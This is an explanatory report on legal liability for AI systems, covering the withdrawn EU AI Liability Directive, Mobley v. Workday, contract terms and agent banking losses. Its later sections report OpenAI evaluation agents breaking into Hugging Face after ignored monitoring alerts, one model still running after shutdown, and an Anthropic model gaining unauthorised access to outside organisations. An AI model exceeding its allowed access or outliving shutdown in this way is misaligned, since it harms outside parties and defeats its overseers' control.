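In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. It would have covered any kind of loss that national law compensates, so it could have helped people who had lost money or suffered discrimination. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law.

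On 22 October 2026, the European Parliament debated the decision to withdraw the directive. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Alex Agius Saliba of the Socialists and Democrats called the withdrawal a big mistake and asked for the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covers the development and testing of AI, and compared faulty AI to a phone charger that explodes at home. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right group, replied that Europe already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which are not yet in force.

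The charger is a poor example for van Sparrentak's case, because the Product Liability Directive already covers software that causes a fire or an injury. The withdrawn proposal would have added help for people like the housing claimant, whose loss is financial and who has to prove that somebody in a complicated chain was careless. The European Commission's *AI Act* page mentions an application for a public benefit as a case where it may be difficult to tell whether AI has unfairly disadvantaged someone. The demand to cover testing is more persuasive, because the directive applies only to products on the market or in service.

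Kokalari reasonably argues that lawmakers can't yet judge rules that have not taken effect. But regulators enforce the AI Act mainly through orders and fines, and fines do not compensate claimants. Claimants can still sue under national fault law without the proposal, so the dispute is about how hard it should be to prove a case.

The split does not follow party lines exactly. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, thinks the AI Act is enough to address the risks of autonomous agents. But in Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, lists Axel Voss among the members of Parliament who see gaps in the law. Voss belongs to the same group as Kokalari.

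### Mobley v. Workday

A related question in American courts is whether a company that supplies decision-making software can be liable alongside the customer who uses it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. In 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the employers, for race, age and disability discrimination.

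Workday argued that the laws Mobley relied on apply to employers and that its customers made the hiring decisions. In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, allowed the main claims to continue. US discrimination law also covers an employer's agents, and Lin found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated part of their traditional role to Workday by using its software to recommend some candidates and reject others. One rejection arrived at 1.50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Lin distinguished the software from a spreadsheet, which an employer might use to sort applicants by its own criteria.

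Lin also considered what would happen if suppliers could never be agents. Suppose a supplier deliberately designed its software to reject graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling the employers that used it. The employers could not be liable for intentional discrimination, because they would not know about it, and the supplier would escape liability because it was not an employer. If the supplier were treated as the employers' agent, it could be held liable.

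Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and the argument that Workday was an employment agency. The remaining claims concern disparate impact, in which a practice disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended it.

In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, open to applicants aged 40 or over whom the software had screened since September 2020. Workday had told the court that its tools were involved in rejecting 1.1 billion applications in that period. In July 2025 Lin extended the collective action to people whose applications had gone through HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired. Workday denies that the software discriminated against anyone, and none of these rulings decided whether it did.

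If more courts accept Lin's reasoning, a supplier's liability will depend on what its component does in the chain. A document reader that copies a number from a payslip looks more like the spreadsheet, while a fraud score that leads to refusal whenever it is high looks more like Workday's software. In the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice applied a similar test under data protection law, asking how strongly SCHUFA's customer relied on the score.

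### Contracts that leave the loss with the customer

Companies usually agree how to divide losses long before any court case. A supplier's standard terms might limit its liability to one year's fees. Suppose the city pays 20,000 euros a year for the document reader. If caseworkers sign five wrongful refusals a day and each costs the city 300 euros to put right, the cost over 250 working days is 375,000 euros. Even if the supplier caused every error, the city would bear at least 355,000 euros.

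Such a term only determines who bears the cost in the end. It does not bind the claimant, who never signed it and can still bring claims against the city or, where the law allows, the supplier. The city could ask for a higher limit, insurance and a duty to help defend claims, but it may be cheaper to spend the money on a second program that checks the incomes.

Customers who use AI agents for their own affairs can be in a worse position, because they are both the victim and the party that signed the contract. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), the American bank JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October that customers who give their login details to an AI agent will bear any losses. The bank also blocks agents that use these details.

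Suppose an agent pays a $900 bill twice and the recipient disappears. The bank will blame the customer for sharing the password. The agent's developer will probably point to terms that exclude such losses. Europe's Product Liability Directive would not help either, because the customer has lost only money.

American payment rules somewhat support the bank's position. If a customer gives another person the means to access an account, that person's transfers generally count as authorised until the customer tells the bank otherwise. It is not settled whether an AI agent counts as a person for this purpose.

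The bank's term is easier to defend than the developer's. A bank can't inspect every agent its customers choose, and if it had to refund their losses, its other customers would share the cost. The developer knows how the agent works and can make it require confirmation before it pays a bill twice. Banks could also give each agent its own login with a spending limit, which would show who made a payment and cap the loss.

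### When many agents of one company harm outsiders

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part, but the break-in does not create the same problem as the housing case because all the agents had the same principal, OpenAI. The agents are not legal persons, so nobody can sue them. An outsider does not have to work out which agent did what before holding OpenAI to account, just as a court can treat a city as a single body.

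Companies have occasionally tried to disclaim responsibility for their software. After the chatbot on Air Canada's website misinformed a passenger about fares, the airline suggested to a Canadian tribunal in 2024 that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the idea and awarded the passenger about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

It is harder to say which law makes the company liable. The Product Liability Directive compensates only natural persons, so it would not cover Hugging Face's own losses. Laws against hacking often require that someone intended the unauthorised access, and OpenAI could reply that nobody did. A negligence claim avoids that problem because it depends on whether the company took reasonable care.

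American authorities examining the incident include a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general and the individual attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida, according to *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026). These inquiries can lead to penalties or new laws, but not necessarily to compensation for anyone affected.

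The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Euronews report that the office had sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and to Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the office considered the documents insufficient.

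Lawyers question whether the Act covers what happened. It exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, and the agents were part of an evaluation. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so the answer may depend largely on whether a test that was supposed to stay inside a company, but didn't, counts as real-world testing. If the exemption applies, the Act's strictest rules for powerful models would not cover some of the riskiest work that companies do with them. Virkkunen maintains that the existing rules are adequate.

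Nguyen and colleagues object to the words "rogue", "autonomous" and "misaligned" for the agents involved. They argue that people at OpenAI set the agents' goals and limits, and that inquiries which begin with the model's behaviour risk building the company's defence for it. They would rather investigate the incident as a conventional failure of safeguards. Washenko (2026), in *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI published an official account in August. From this and the company's other disclosures, Nguyen and colleagues assembled a chronology:

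| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI knew | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | A team had noticed agents using the internet in ways the rules did not allow | Did not shut the agents down |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool had raised an alert | Staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
| 5 July | A further alert revealed a serious breach of an internal system | Made partial fixes and resumed the evaluation on 7 July |
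| 20 July | Its own models had taken part in the break-in of 10 to 13 July | Shut down the research models on 23 July and found one still running on 29 July |

OpenAI's report also acknowledges that the company had deliberately loosened its rules for some of this work.

This chronology strongly supports looking at management. Before 26 May, OpenAI might have argued that nobody could have expected what the agents did. By 7 July it had received three warnings, and people decided to continue. On Königs's view, the agents' unpredictability would not excuse a careless decision.

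Nguyen and colleagues go too far, however, when they describe a model's outputs as simply the result of human decisions. Investigators need to know how the agents behaved to judge what OpenAI could have foreseen and which safeguards would have worked. A court would also have to decide what a reasonably careful AI company would do after such a warning, and the industry has few settled standards for comparison. The public record comes largely from OpenAI, and the outside researchers who examined the incident did not assess how effective its safeguards were.

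Some lawmakers want to make such cases easier to decide. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news outlet Transformer in December 2026, describes a discussion draft in the US Congress called the SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Under such a rule, a company could no longer defend itself by showing that no employee meant the agents to break in. The draft is not law and has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Stanciuc writes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.
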